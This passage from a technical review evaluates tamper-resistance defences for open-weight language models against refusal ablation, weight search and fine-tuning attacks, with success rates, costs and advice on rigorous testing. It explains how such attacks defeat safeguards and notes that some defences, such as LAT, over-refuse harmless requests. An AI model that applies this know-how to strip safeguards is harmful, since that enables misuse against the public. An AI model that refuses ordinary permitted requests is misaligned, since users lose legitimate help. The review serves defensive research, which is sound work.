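Here *k* is the number of directions the attacker removes, and *σₖ* is the strength of the *k*th strongest decoy pattern. *ρ* is the strength of everything in the measurements apart from the decoys, and *ρ*ᵣ is the part due to refusal. The formula holds only if the decoys are exactly at right angles to refusal and *σₖ* is larger than *ρ*.

Suppose an attacker removes one direction, and the decoy has strength 40, the refusal part has strength 3, and everything else has strength 8. The overlap is then at most 3/32, or 0.094, so the removal takes away at most 0.094², or 0.9%, of the refusal signal at that point in the network.

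Protection weakens as the attacker removes more directions, because the decoys share a limited total strength *B*. The *k*th decoy pattern can be no stronger than *B*/√*k*. With *B* = 40 and *k* = 16, that limit is 10, and the bound on the overlap becomes 3/(10 − 8) = 1.5. The formula then no longer guarantees any protection, since no overlap can exceed 1.

Tests on Llama 3 showed the same weakness. The attack's success rate rose from 4% when the attacker removed one direction to 39% with 16 and 79% with 32, almost the same as the undefended model's 80%. A slightly different version of the decoys held the rate to 5% with 16 directions, so small changes in their design can make a large difference.

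More data did not help the attacker. With 1,024 prompts of each kind instead of 32, the success rate was still between 6% and 12%, because the decoy causes a consistent error and extra prompts reduce only random error. When the attacker tried to find and delete the planted neurons, the success rate reached at most 17%.

### Fixed attacks and a 200-trial search

The standard ablation in these tests is a fixed procedure that measures a direction in each layer once and removes it. Muhamed and colleagues also ran an automated search that edits the weights permanently. It runs 200 trials to find settings that reduce refusals while changing the model's behaviour on harmless prompts as little as possible. A search takes 30 to 60 minutes on one A100, which costs $1.50 to $3 at the hypothetical $3 per chip-hour used earlier.

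The table gives results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The success rates are averages from three judges, and the search column shows the most successful of the 200 trials. The last two columns give, for each model before any attack, the share of 250 harmless but harmful-sounding prompts that it answered in full and its score out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation.

| Defence | Standard ablation | 200-trial search | Harmless prompts answered | Answer quality |
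|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 88.7% | 94.8% | 7.89 |
| LAT | 6.8% | 82.3% | 20.8% | 7.52 |
| ReFAT | 4.4% | 85.3% | 60.4% | 7.37 |
| Circuit breakers | 1.1% | 24.0% | 95.6% | 7.73 |
| RepBend | 4.8% | 1.3% | 98.4% | 7.69 |
| DDO | 1.8% | 18.0% | 91.6% | 7.38 |

All five defences held up against the standard ablation, but only RepBend also held up against the search. The search almost completely undid LAT and ReFAT, and it got past circuit breakers and DDO about a fifth of the time.

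The number of trials is not the only possible explanation for the difference. The standard attack changes activations and the search changes weights, so LAT and ReFAT may have failed because they trained against the wrong kind of change. Results after one, 20 and 200 trials of the same search would separate the two explanations. RepBend's lower figure under search also shows that the search is not just a stronger version of the standard attack. Because an attacker could try both, the relevant figure for RepBend is the higher one, 4.8%.

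The results in the search column also vary by chance. Repeated 200-trial searches differed by about 3 percentage points, so DDO's lead over circuit breakers is modest. Muhamed and colleagues suggest that RepBend did best because its training spreads refusal across many weights, whereas DDO's edits are concentrated in a few places. They call this explanation plausible but did not test it directly.

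### Measuring again after each ablation

An attacker can ablate one set of directions, measure the altered model, ablate any new directions found, and repeat. Muhamed and colleagues tried up to eight rounds of this, at about two minutes a round. They tested it against a version of DDO with more varied decoys, designed to resist attackers who remove several directions.

The success rate at the worst point was between 58% and 75% for all four defences in the table. The undefended model's rate was 73%, lower than the 85.1% above because this test used a single, stricter judge, so the rates here are not comparable with that figure. The last column applies TamperBench's limit on capability loss, giving the highest success rate among rounds in which the model kept at least 90% of its pre-attack MT-Bench score.

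| Defence | Highest success rate | Round | Answer quality in that round | Highest success rate within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 1 | 7.47 | 73% |
| Circuit breakers | 75% | 3 | 7.11 | 75% |
| DDO | 65% | 5 | 6.17 | 29% |
| ReFAT | 60% | 7 | 3.46 | No round qualified |
| RepBend | 58% | 7 | 6.62 | 43% |

By this measure, circuit breakers added about four minutes to the attack and otherwise hindered it little. DDO and RepBend look considerably better than in their worst-case figures, because the later rounds damaged the model. The ReFAT model's answer quality fell sharply to 2.46 in the first round, so an attacker would gain little from continuing.

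These quality scores are erratic, though. RepBend's rose from 4.00 after one round to 8.29 after two, which is higher than its score before the attack. A separately tuned version of DDO also peaked at 75%, in the eighth round, but its quality score had fallen to 2.95 by then. The overlap bound gives no guarantee here because the attacker's measurements change after every round.

### Refusals of harmless requests

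The LAT model failed to give a full answer to four in five of the harmless prompts, which include questions like how to kill a process in Linux. This makes its 6.8% in the standard test look less impressive, because that test counts only harmful answers and a model can do well on it by refusing nearly everything.

DDO slightly increased refusals of harmless prompts. Muhamed and colleagues corrected this with a second edit that removes a direction associated with needless refusals. The share of harmless prompts answered rose from 91.6% to 99.2%, but the success rate of the 200-trial search also rose, from 18.0% to 22.3%.

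RepBend's excellent record may depend on careful tuning. Chua and colleagues found that, with RepBend, Llama 3.1 refused 88% of harmless test prompts and Qwen 2.5 refused all of them. In their tests, circuit breakers caused almost no increase in refusals of harmless prompts.

Xie and colleagues report that circuit breakers lowered Llama 3's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 75.44 to 42.84. The lower figure is probably a copying error, because their table gives the same GSM8K and general-knowledge scores for circuit breakers on Mistral, a different model, and Chua and colleagues found no loss in mathematics on Llama 3.1. DeepRefusal lowered Llama 3's MT-Bench score from 6.89 to 5.94 in its inventors' own tests.

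Coalson and Hong report that their models complied with 88.5% of harmless requests on average, compared with 70.5% to 77.8% for models with other defences. The average gives equal weight to everyday instructions, which nearly every model follows, and to 50 harmless prompts that sound harmful. On those 50 prompts, average compliance across five models was 92% with no defence, 80% with Fail-Closed Alignment, 61% with LAT and 60% with DeepRefusal.

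DDO kept the success rate of standard ablation below 10% on all six model families in the main comparison. The rate was much higher for rival defences on some families, such as 77.6% for circuit breakers on Qwen3, but those defences had far fewer tuning trials.

DDO's 0% on Mistral is hard to interpret. Judges found that the edited model gave fewer harmful answers to plain requests than the original, even though its refusals, counted by keyword, fell from 58% to 18%. Keyword counts are crude, but the two results together suggest that many replies were neither refusals nor harmful answers.

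### Attackers who fine-tune

Muhamed and colleagues did not study fine-tuning. DDO interferes with a measurement that fine-tuning does not use, so none of these results is evidence that DDO would slow down an attacker who trains the model on harmful examples.

They also assume that the attacker cannot get the model as it was before DDO. They suggest that hosting platforms could harden models that others have uploaded, but this would achieve little if the original were still available elsewhere. DDO is most useful when a developer applies it before the first release.

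The other defences have similar gaps. Xie and colleagues exclude fine-tuning from DeepRefusal's scope, while TAR and SEAM were built to resist fine-tuning and do not reliably withstand ablation. Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data does not rely on refusal, but developers have to choose it when training starts.

Combining defences is an obvious next step. Kuo and colleagues added simulated ablation to the training of existing safeguards. They report that this reduced the success rates of both ablation and attacks that supply the start of an answer by 10% to 20%. An attacker would still succeed often, but a developer could give one model some protection against both attacks.

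## How defences hold up as attackers search more

Tamper resistance depends on how long an attacker keeps trying. On Llama 3 with latent adversarial training, one fixed ablation procedure had a 6.8% success rate, but the best of 200 trials reached 82.3%. Either figure alone would mislead someone deciding whether to release the model.

A curve can show both. It plots the highest success rate that an attacker has reached after *N* trials:

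*S*(*N*) = highest *A*(*s*) among the first *N* settings for which *L*(*s*) ≤ *b*

As before, *A* is the attack success rate, *L* is the capability loss and *b* is the largest loss the attacker will accept. The curve never falls, because the attacker can always go back to an earlier setting.

Two defences can change places along the curve. Suppose 3% of settings defeat defence X, each getting answers to 90% of harmful requests, while the other settings get none. Against defence Y, every setting gets answers to 30%. An attacker who picks settings at random will reach 90% × (1 − 0.97ᴺ) against X on average, and 30% against Y:

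| Trials | Success against X | Success against Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 30% |
| 10 | 23.6% | 30% |
| 50 | 70.4% | 30% |
| 200 | 89.8% | 30% |

X would probably look perfect in a test with one setting, but from the 14th trial onwards Y is the better defence on average. A test with one fixed attack also favours the defence because designers who know the attack can adjust the defence until that attack fails.

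### Five runs of the same attack

In December 2024, Qi, Wei and colleagues retested two defences in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, using models that the defences' inventors had released. The first defence, TAR, trains a model against simulated fine-tuning. They tested a version meant to remove knowledge of biological weapons. The second, RepNoise, trains a model to turn its activations on harmful questions into noise. RepNoise's inventors had reported that their model still refused over 90% of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

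Qi and colleagues repeated the RepNoise test with its inventors' code and data, changing only the order of the training examples. The original code used the same order every time, so every run gave the same result. When they shuffled the examples randomly and ran each setting five times, the results varied widely. At two of the three settings they reran, the most harmful of the five models scored almost as high for harmfulness as an undefended Llama 2 model after the same attack.

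TAR had the same weakness. The defended model scored about 25% on a four-option exam on hazardous biology, no better than guessing. According to the TAR paper, two of three fine-tuning attacks failed completely and the third raised the score to about 45%. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, and the best run of each raised the score to over 60%, close to the model's score before TAR. The published figures fell within the range of the reruns, so they were real results, but they came from too few runs of each attack.

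If an attack succeeds in 30% of runs, five runs will all fail only 17% of the time, compared with 70% for a single run. Repeated runs therefore count towards the search budget, even when the attacker changes nothing between them.

Qi and colleagues also made the attacks work better and more consistently with other small changes, such as replacing the TAR inventors' training code with a widely used public library. A slightly different training schedule, which the TAR paper had not tested, had a similar effect. TAR's protection seemed to rely partly on fine-tuning being unstable in its first few steps, and a more stable run avoided much of the damage.

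Averaging the results of different attacks hid another failure. The early version of the TAR paper that Qi and colleagues examined reported the average result of 28 attacks, 20 of which were the same kind of fine-tuning on the same data with different settings. Only two used LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that needs less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights, and those two largely broke the defence. If two attacks raised the exam score to 60% and the other 26 left it at 27%, the average would be 29%. The defence would look successful, but an attacker would use one of the two attacks that work.

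Qi and colleagues got the first released TAR model to score above 45% without altering it, by putting the exam questions in a chat format and taking the answers from the full replies. A second version of TAR fixed this. Fine-tuning a RepNoise model on just 100 harmless examples restored much of its tendency to answer harmful questions, so tests that use only harmful training data can also miss failures.

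### Claimed steps and measured steps

The review by Casper and colleagues, first published in September 2025, describes a similar gap across the field. Papers on defences often report that a model withstood fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When outside researchers tested such defences, the best lasted only several hundred fine-tuning steps.

Those figures use different units, which exaggerates the gap. At a batch size of 32, 300 steps would process 9,600 examples, so a defence could withstand "thousands of examples", as claimed, and still fail within a few hundred steps.

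The difference in units does not explain the discrepancy for TAR. In the version that Qi and colleagues examined, Tamirisa and colleagues claimed resistance for up to 5,000 steps, but Qi and colleagues' attacks largely succeeded within 1,000. Tamirisa and colleagues later changed "thousands of steps" in their abstract to "hundreds". In a November talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper (2025) put the limit for current techniques even lower, at a few dozen steps or perhaps a couple of hundred.

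A few hundred steps of fine-tuning cost little on a small model. The forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* estimates that 10,000 steps cost around $200 in one study of small models, or about 2 cents a step. At that price, a 300-step run costs $6 and 40 such runs cost $240. The post also notes that nobody has rigorously studied how the number of steps needed changes with model size.

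An attacker can train one model for more steps or start again with different settings, and a defence might resist one approach better than the other. *TamperTest*, a testing framework from 2026, covers the first approach by tracking safety and capability throughout a fine-tuning run instead of only before and after it. It summarizes the run in a single score, the tamper resistance integral, which makes models easier to compare but may not show when the safeguards failed. A model whose safeguards hold fully for half the run and then fail could get the same score as one whose safeguards are half-broken from the start.

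### Twenty settings out of 96

Kuo and colleagues measured how attack success rises with the number of settings tried. They used versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model protected by TAR and by SEAM, two defences built to resist fine-tuning. They ablated the refusal direction at one layer at a time, trying three strengths per layer, for a total of 96 settings.

The table gives the percentage of harmful requests the models answered in each of three standard collections. "Random" settings are a random sample of the 96. "Chosen" settings are those that did best on a separate set of validation requests.

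| Defence and requests | 1 random | 20 random | 1 chosen | 10 chosen | All 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAM, BeaverTails | 4% | 39% | 58% | 70% | 73% |
| SEAM, AdvBench | 4% | 49% | 84% | 96% | 96% |
| SEAM, HarmBench | 5% | 56% | 8% | 93% | 93% |
| TAR, BeaverTails | 5% | 19% | 6% | 15% | 26% |
| TAR, AdvBench | 13% | 52% | 30% | 52% | 68% |
| TAR, HarmBench | 30% | 66% | 40% | 61% | 77% |

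Kuo and colleagues write that 20 random settings recovered 60% of the full search's success on average. Their appendix gives 66% for the same model, which fits the table better. Ten chosen settings recovered 85%.

SEAM behaves like defence X in the earlier example. A random setting got answers to only about 4% of the AdvBench requests, but a single setting chosen from validation results got answers to 84%. A few settings must therefore break SEAM almost completely while most do nearly nothing, and someone who tested one setting at random would probably have concluded that SEAM resists ablation. Choosing from validation results can also fail. On HarmBench, the top choice got answers to only 8% of requests, but the top five together got answers to 90%.

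The table leaves out the work of choosing settings, since the attacker first has to test all 96 on the validation requests. With 50 validation requests, that takes 4,800 answers. Attacking 1,000 other requests then takes another 10,000, for a total of 14,800, compared with 96,000 for trying every setting on every request. An attacker with only one request would need fewer answers by trying all 96 settings on it directly.

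The scoring favours the attacker because it uses the best setting for each request. The single-setting columns better indicate what one published model could do.

This matters most for TAR on HarmBench. The TAR model answered 29% of requests before any attack and 30% after a random ablation. Much of the rise to 77% probably comes from giving the model 96 chances to answer, rather than from a setting that disables its refusals. The judge also has 96 chances to pass a failed answer by mistake.

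That row is also inconsistent with a different table in the same paper, which gives TAR's full-search result on HarmBench as 33%. Kuo and colleagues do not explain the difference. The two tables also differ slightly on AdvBench, with 62% and 68%. Leaving out the doubtful row hardly changes the table's averages, which become 63% for 20 random settings and 86% for ten chosen ones.

Kuo and colleagues also argue that the search budget does not need to grow with model size. Twenty random settings recovered 64% of the full result for models with 1 billion parameters and 66% for models with 8 billion, although the larger models have twice as many settings. But they leave their results for the 3-billion-parameter models out of this argument, and those average only about 43%. Three sizes with no steady trend are not enough to show how the budget changes with size.

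Attacks can also work much better together than alone. On the 3-billion-parameter SEAM model, ablation got answers to 41% of BeaverTails requests, supplying the first few words of a compliant answer got 20%, and combining the two got 80%. On the larger TAR model, however, combining them lowered the success rate on AdvBench from 62% to 43%. A tester therefore cannot predict how well a combination will work by testing each attack separately.

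### Adding ablation to the training

Kuo and colleagues' method, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), trains a model with simulated ablation. ("Abliteration" is a common name for permanently ablating refusal.) During training, ART finds the layer at which ablation makes harmful answers most likely. It then changes the weights to make those answers less likely when the model is ablated, while a second term in the training loss preserves the original model's safe replies.

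Developers can use ART alone or add it to another defence. These are the success rates on Llama 3.1 8B:

| Defence | Fine-tuning attack | Ablation attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 99.0% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65.0% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98.0% |
| SEAM and ART | 73.6% | 78.0% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83.0% |
| TAR and ART | 43.0% | 67.0% |

ART alone did nothing against fine-tuning but made ablation much less effective. TAR and ART together gave the best protection against fine-tuning and nearly the best against ablation, but an attacker using ablation still got answers to two thirds of the requests.

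TAR's figure is 83% here but 26% in the earlier table, although both come from ablating a Llama 3.1 model and testing it on BeaverTails requests. Kuo and colleagues used a different judge and a separate portion of the requests for this comparison, so figures are comparable only within a table.

ART can also make models refuse more harmless requests. On a small Gemma 3 model, it cut the success rate of ablation from 93% to 49% but raised these refusals from 0% to 11%. Refusals also rose from 3% to 9% when Kuo and colleagues added ART to SEAM, but fell from 13.5% to 5% when they added it to TAR.

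The test may also overstate ART's robustness, because it used the same kind of ablation as the training. An attacker could instead remove several directions at once, or measure the model again after each removal, as Muhamed and colleagues did with DDO. Kuo and colleagues present ART as a first attempt and conclude that a defence which leaves harmful knowledge in the model will remain vulnerable to simple attacks.

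### Forty trials for each attack

The broadest test so far is TamperBench, in which Hossain and colleagues ran nine attacks on 21 models with up to 8 billion parameters. Two of the attacks fine-tune a model on harmless text, to represent users who weaken a safeguard by accident. Six fine-tune it on harmful examples in various forms, and the last changes only the numerical form of the prompt. Hossain and colleagues used a Bayesian optimizer to run 40 trials of each fine-tuning attack on each model. They then discarded any altered model that lost more than 10% of its score on a general knowledge test and kept the most harmful of the rest.

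For each of the 21 models, at least one attack pushed harmfulness above 0.74 on the StrongREJECT scale, which runs from 0 to 1. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached between 0.86 and 0.90. Some had little safety training to begin with, and one Mistral model already scored 0.64 before any attack.

Luck slightly inflates these maximums, but the search was also inefficient. The optimizer maximized only harmfulness, and the capability limit was applied afterwards, so many trials may have gone to models too damaged to be useful to an attacker. An optimizer that took the limit into account might have found more harmful models within it in the same number of trials.

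Jailbreak-tuning, which trains a model on harmful examples that include phrases typical of a jailbreak, was the most effective attack on 14 of the 21 models. Its average score was 0.84, only slightly higher than the 0.82 for ordinary harmful fine-tuning and 0.81 for the LoRA version, so a defender who blocked only jailbreak-tuning would have gained almost nothing.

Five of the models were versions of Llama 3 8B with built-in defences: TAR, LAT, ReFAT, circuit breakers and CRL. CRL trains a model to group its activations on harmful prompts together, so that it cannot give detailed answers to them. CRL lowered the average harmfulness after accidental tampering from 0.35 to 0.26 but left the average after deliberate tampering unchanged at 0.85. ReFAT, LAT and circuit breakers also gave little or no protection. TamperBench did not include ablation, the attack ReFAT was designed for, so the result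 shows only that ReFAT's protection does not carry over to fine-tuning.

TAR lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, more than any other defence, but it also made the model much worse at the ten-option knowledge test. Before any attack, the TAR model scored 18%, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Part of this drop came from answers in the wrong format, as the score rose to 24% when a language model graded the answers instead of a simple text search.

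Other researchers found similar damage. In Kuo and colleagues' tests, TAR lowered Llama 3.1's score on MMLU, a four-option knowledge test, from 68.0% to 47.4%. The improved biology version of TAR that Qi and colleagues tested scored 4.8% on school mathematics problems, down from 74.4%, and often answered questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense. It also complied with more harmful requests on other subjects than the original model (32% compared with 22% on one test).

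TAR's losses make the 10% limit hard to interpret, because Hossain and colleagues applied it to each defended model's own score. An attacked version of TAR could pass with a score of about 16%, whereas an attacked version of the undefended model needed about 40%. Using each model's own score makes sense for testing whether an attack damaged the model, but the undefended model is a better baseline for judging whether the result would be useful to an attacker.

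Larger models were no safer than smaller ones in preliminary tests, which included only two large models. After a 30-trial search with LoRA, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 0.86 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model scored 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter models in the same families. The larger models reached these scores with fewer trials and fewer training examples. Jailbreak-tuning gave almost the same result on both sizes of Qwen3, 0.88 and 0.89.

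The attack on the numerical form of the prompt, which changes activations but not weights, had a comparatively mild effect on the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. But it was the only attack that took too much compute to tune, so its result comes from a single untuned trial, while the other attacks had 40 trials each. The result is therefore weak evidence that models resist this kind of tampering.

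### Using search to improve a defence

Developers must also choose settings for defences, such as how long to train and how much weight to give each goal. Hossain and colleagues applied seven defences to each of three models, using the settings from the original papers. Most of the defences barely changed the outcome of the attacks. Two, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut the Llama models' knowledge scores to between 7% and 9%, below the 10% expected from guessing, but the attacked models still produced harmful answers.

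Poor settings might explain some of these failures, so Hossain and colleagues also tuned two of the defences, Booster and a version of TAR. Booster trains a model so that a step of harmful fine-tuning teaches it as little as possible. They tuned each defence against a weakened attack, with a short training run and mostly harmless data, in three stages:

1. A 40-trial search found the strongest version of the weakened attack on the undefended model.
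2. A second search tuned the defence to minimize harmfulness after that attack.
3. New searches looked for the best weakened and full-strength attacks on the tuned defence.

The third stage is essential because the second stage produces a defence tailored to one attack, and testing it against only that attack would make it look stronger than it is.

Tuning Booster cut the harmfulness score after the weakened attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on a Llama 3 base model. Tuning TAR cut the score from 0.39 to 0.22 on the instruction-trained Llama 3. In five of six cases, the tuned defence also reduced the model's capability less than the default version did, so the default settings were often poor for both safety and capability.

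Against the full-strength attack, every version of both defences, tuned or not, scored at least 0.82. Booster's score of 0.07 against the weak attack could still matter to a developer worried about accidental tampering, since a customer's training data might contain a few harmful examples. But someone who wants to remove the safeguards has no reason to use the weak attack.

### What a good test reports

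Qi and colleagues compare the problem to rating safes. A safe with a TL-15 rating can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. From the rating, a buyer knows what the testers tried and for how long, but has no guarantee that the safe is unbreakable. A comparable claim about a model might be that testers using ablation and fine-tuning got answers to fewer than 10% of harmful requests after 200 trials of up to 1,000 steps each, while keeping at least 90% of the model's ability.

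To support such a claim, researchers should report attack success at several budgets, such as one, ten and 100 trials, for both the defended model and the undefended original. They should repeat the most successful attacks with different random seeds and test them on new requests. They should also report how much work each trial takes, because 100 ablations and 100 fine-tuning runs are very different amounts of work, and say whether one altered model produced all the successes or each request had its own search.

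The choice of attacks matters as much as the number of trials. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 paper, argues that testing only fine-tuning is insufficient, because people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or activations with far fewer resources. Against SEAM, for example, a single well-chosen ablation got answers to most of the requests in two of the three collections. A report should show results for each type of attack separately and lead with the most successful, because an average depends on how many versions of each attack the testers happened to include.

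Capability should be measured with more than one test. The biology version of TAR lost about 11 points on a general knowledge exam but almost all of its ability to solve mathematics problems. A low harmfulness score can also result from a weak model. After deliberate tampering, the smallest Qwen3 base model scored 0.76 and the 8-billion-parameter one scored 0.84. The two refused about equally often, but the smaller model's answers were less specific and convincing.

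Testers should report refusals of harmless requests alongside these results, covering both everyday requests and ones that only sound harmful, and count nonsensical answers separately from refusals. They should also check the results with a second judge. With a small trained judge in place of GPT-4o mini, TAR's average harmfulness after deliberate attacks in TamperBench was 0.41, compared with 0.76 for the undefended model. On that measure, TAR looks much more effective than the worst-case scores suggest.

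The hardest part is including an adaptive attacker, since no standard list of attacks can cover what someone would do after studying a particular defence. Qi and colleagues found a more reliable attack on TAR by working out why some of the original attacks had failed. Adaptive attacks require skilled people who know how the defence works, preferably from outside the team that built it. If they fail, the report should say how long they tried.

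Casper and colleagues point out that even ordinary fine-tuning has too many settings to test every combination, and that nobody yet knows which attacks a test must include and which are redundant. Screening designs could help researchers find out.

Few developers publish any results of this kind. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten of the most downloaded language-model families released between January and October 2025. Only OpenAI reported testing its models against tampering, for gpt-oss, and no developer mentioned training models to resist it. The other developers may have run tests without publishing the results, but their users have no way to know.

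## Removing dangerous knowledge instead of training refusal

Most of the defences described so far try to stop a model from using dangerous knowledge that it still has. A developer could instead try to release a model that lacks the knowledge. The argument for this has four steps:

1. Steering and ablation change how a model uses what it has learned, but they add almost no information.
2. If the model never learned a subject, no setting of them will produce correct answers about it.
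3. An attacker therefore has to supply the knowledge, by fine-tuning the model or by putting documents in its prompt.
4. Supplying the knowledge is much harder than searching for a setting.

The first step is close to true by construction. Ablation only subtracts, and a steering direction is a few thousand numbers that stay the same for every question, far too few to store a textbook's worth of information. If the second step is also true, the share *q* of working settings is zero. The chance of success, 1 − (1 − *q*)ᴺ, is then zero for any number of trials *N*, so a better search method would not help. The measured attack success rate could still be high, because an altered model might comply with every request but give wrong answers.

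### Filtering the training data

O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text, with and without filtering. Their filter flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list that a language model had compiled from about 24,000 biology documents. A small classifier could then check whether a flagged document was really about a dangerous subject. The filter took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and dropped every flagged document, which removed 8.4% of the main training set, much of it harmless.

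The researchers measured the results with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of weapons-related biology that is fairly harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, so they removed questions whose answers other models could guess without reading the question. They also made a harder version, in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models scored about as well as random guessing on the harder version. Their scores for general knowledge, common sense and reading did not noticeably fall.

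The closest test of the second step was an attack that optimized changes to the models' activations on 32 practice questions. It raised the filtered models' scores on the multiple-choice version but not on the harder version. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the attack found a general trick for choosing between answers, but they did not test this. If they are right, the result supports the argument.

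The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of biology text, more than ten times as much as defences added after training withstood. The fine-tuning text was still only 0.06% as large as the models' training data. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles did not raise the filtered models' scores.

Supplying documents was much easier. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the abstract was in the prompt. Adding circuit breakers, which scramble a model's activations on harmful subjects, largely prevented this. But no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and documents together. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right document could read it themselves, so the model adds little. This argument applies less to a more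 capable model that can combine many documents and explain them to a beginner.

### What a filter misses

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) note that GPT-2 picked up some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents. They therefore trained a classifier to remove individual words and phrases from training data, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. After this filtering, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model would after 1/7,000 of the training compute. Removing whole documents was much less effective, with an equivalent figure of about 1/30.

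The filtered models still produced medical answers, and some were fluent but false. One answer described dry lips as a possible symptom of cancer or heart disease.

Missing labels are a bigger problem. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) filtered out virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language. When half of the training data had no labels, the filtered models still learned these subjects about as well as an ordinary model does after 85% of its training.

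Even a perfect filter might leave enough harmless facts for a model to work out dangerous ones, a possibility that Casper and colleagues list as an open question. Some evidence comes from protein language models, which learn to predict the building blocks of proteins much as other models predict words. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data, then fine-tuned a filtered model only on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins. Its predictions about mutations in viral proteins improved enough to close 63% of the gap with the original unfiltered model, or 33% on a separate set of measurements. Data that pass the filter can therefore restore part of an ability if they are closely related to it. The Wikipedia articles in O'Brien and colleagues' test were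 not closely related to the ability that had been filtered out.

Some skills are too general to filter out. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works best for whole fields of science or engineering, and poorly for tendencies such as rudeness. They are unsure whether filtering can limit hacking, which uses many of the same skills as defending a network. Roland and colleagues' filtered models were worse at predicting the text of cybersecurity papers, but a model could learn to find flaws in software from ordinary code. Removing that code would ruin the model for programming, one of its main uses. Filtering seems to offer little protection against cyberattacks, and open-weight models are already only months behind closed ones in this area.

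Filtering can also fail on subjects that seem suitable for it. Casper and colleagues cite a finding that one implementation was ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss, but developers publish too little about their filters for a proper comparison. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists filtering among the most durable defences available, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that researchers do not yet know which capabilities it works for.

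### Newer filtered models

Three of the 2026 studies found that filtering has a larger effect on larger models. Rathi and Radford tested models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, Maiwald and colleagues up to 3 billion, and Roland and colleagues up to 5 billion. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models mostly learn the general structure of language, which they can learn from any text, while larger ones learn more subject-specific knowledge. All of these models were smaller than O'Brien and colleagues', and the leading open-weight models are far larger.

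The studies agree less about how long the effect lasts under fine-tuning. In *DETER* (2026), Glarou and Jaggi filtered out the fifth of the training data with the most medical content for a model with 1 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on 100,000 tokens of medical papers, the model predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. O'Brien and colleagues used about 3,000 times as much text.

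The smaller model and the choice of test probably each explain part of the difference. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their style and vocabulary, without learning the particular facts an exam requires. A measure of resistance in tokens therefore means little unless it is reported with the test used to define recovery.

Glarou and Jaggi also tried to strengthen filtering. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. This raised the amount of fine-tuning needed from 0.10 million tokens to 2.09 million and barely reduced performance on general text. That is about 21 times as much fine-tuning, but still only 0.01% of the model's training data.

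O'Brien and colleagues had tried something similar by training their filtered models on biology papers that a language model had rewritten to be false. This often raised the models' scores on the dangerous subject. The researchers suspect the false papers still familiarized the models with biology, which helped them guess.

Maiwald and colleagues found that restoring their largest model's ability to predict viral proteins cost between $47 and $79 in computing, compared with about $15 for a model with 650 million parameters. The larger model needs about four times as much computation per token, so it may not have needed more data than the smaller one.

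### Unlearning after training

A developer has to filter before training, but can apply unlearning to a finished model. A common method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), makes the model's activations on dangerous text resemble a random vector *r*. In simplified form, it minimizes

|*x*(dangerous) − *r*|² + *λ*|*x*(ordinary) − *x*₀(ordinary)|²

Here *x* is the model's activations at a chosen layer and *x*₀ is the original model's. The second term keeps activations on ordinary text close to their original values, and *λ* sets the balance between the two terms. Training can satisfy the formula by scrambling the activations whenever the subject comes up, without removing the facts from the weights. A little fine-tuning can undo the scrambling.

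In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) applied eight unlearning methods to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and saved eight versions from each method. They attacked these and one public model, 65 in total, using five attacks that change the prompt and six that change the activations or weights.

The table gives WMDP-Bio scores for the best version from five of the methods. Random guessing scores about 25%. The last column gives the score out of 10 on MT-Bench, the conversation test, before any attack.

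| Method | After unlearning | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| Circuit breakers | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 7.1 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

Before the attacks, models treated with circuit breakers or ELM (erasure of language memory) scored near random guessing and lost little conversational ability. Tampering then restored 91% of the knowledge that circuit breakers had removed and all of what ELM had removed. Only TAR resisted tampering well, but the TAR model could barely hold a conversation. A developer who tested the models only with prompts would have greatly overestimated most of these methods.

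Che and colleagues found that 16 steps of fine-tuning could undo leading unlearning methods. So few steps are unlikely to have taught the models a whole field of biology, which suggests the knowledge was still there. O'Brien and colleagues' experiment with Wikipedia articles is even better evidence of this. Training on the articles quickly restored the scores of models with circuit breakers but did nothing for filtered models, which should also have improved if the articles had contained the answers.

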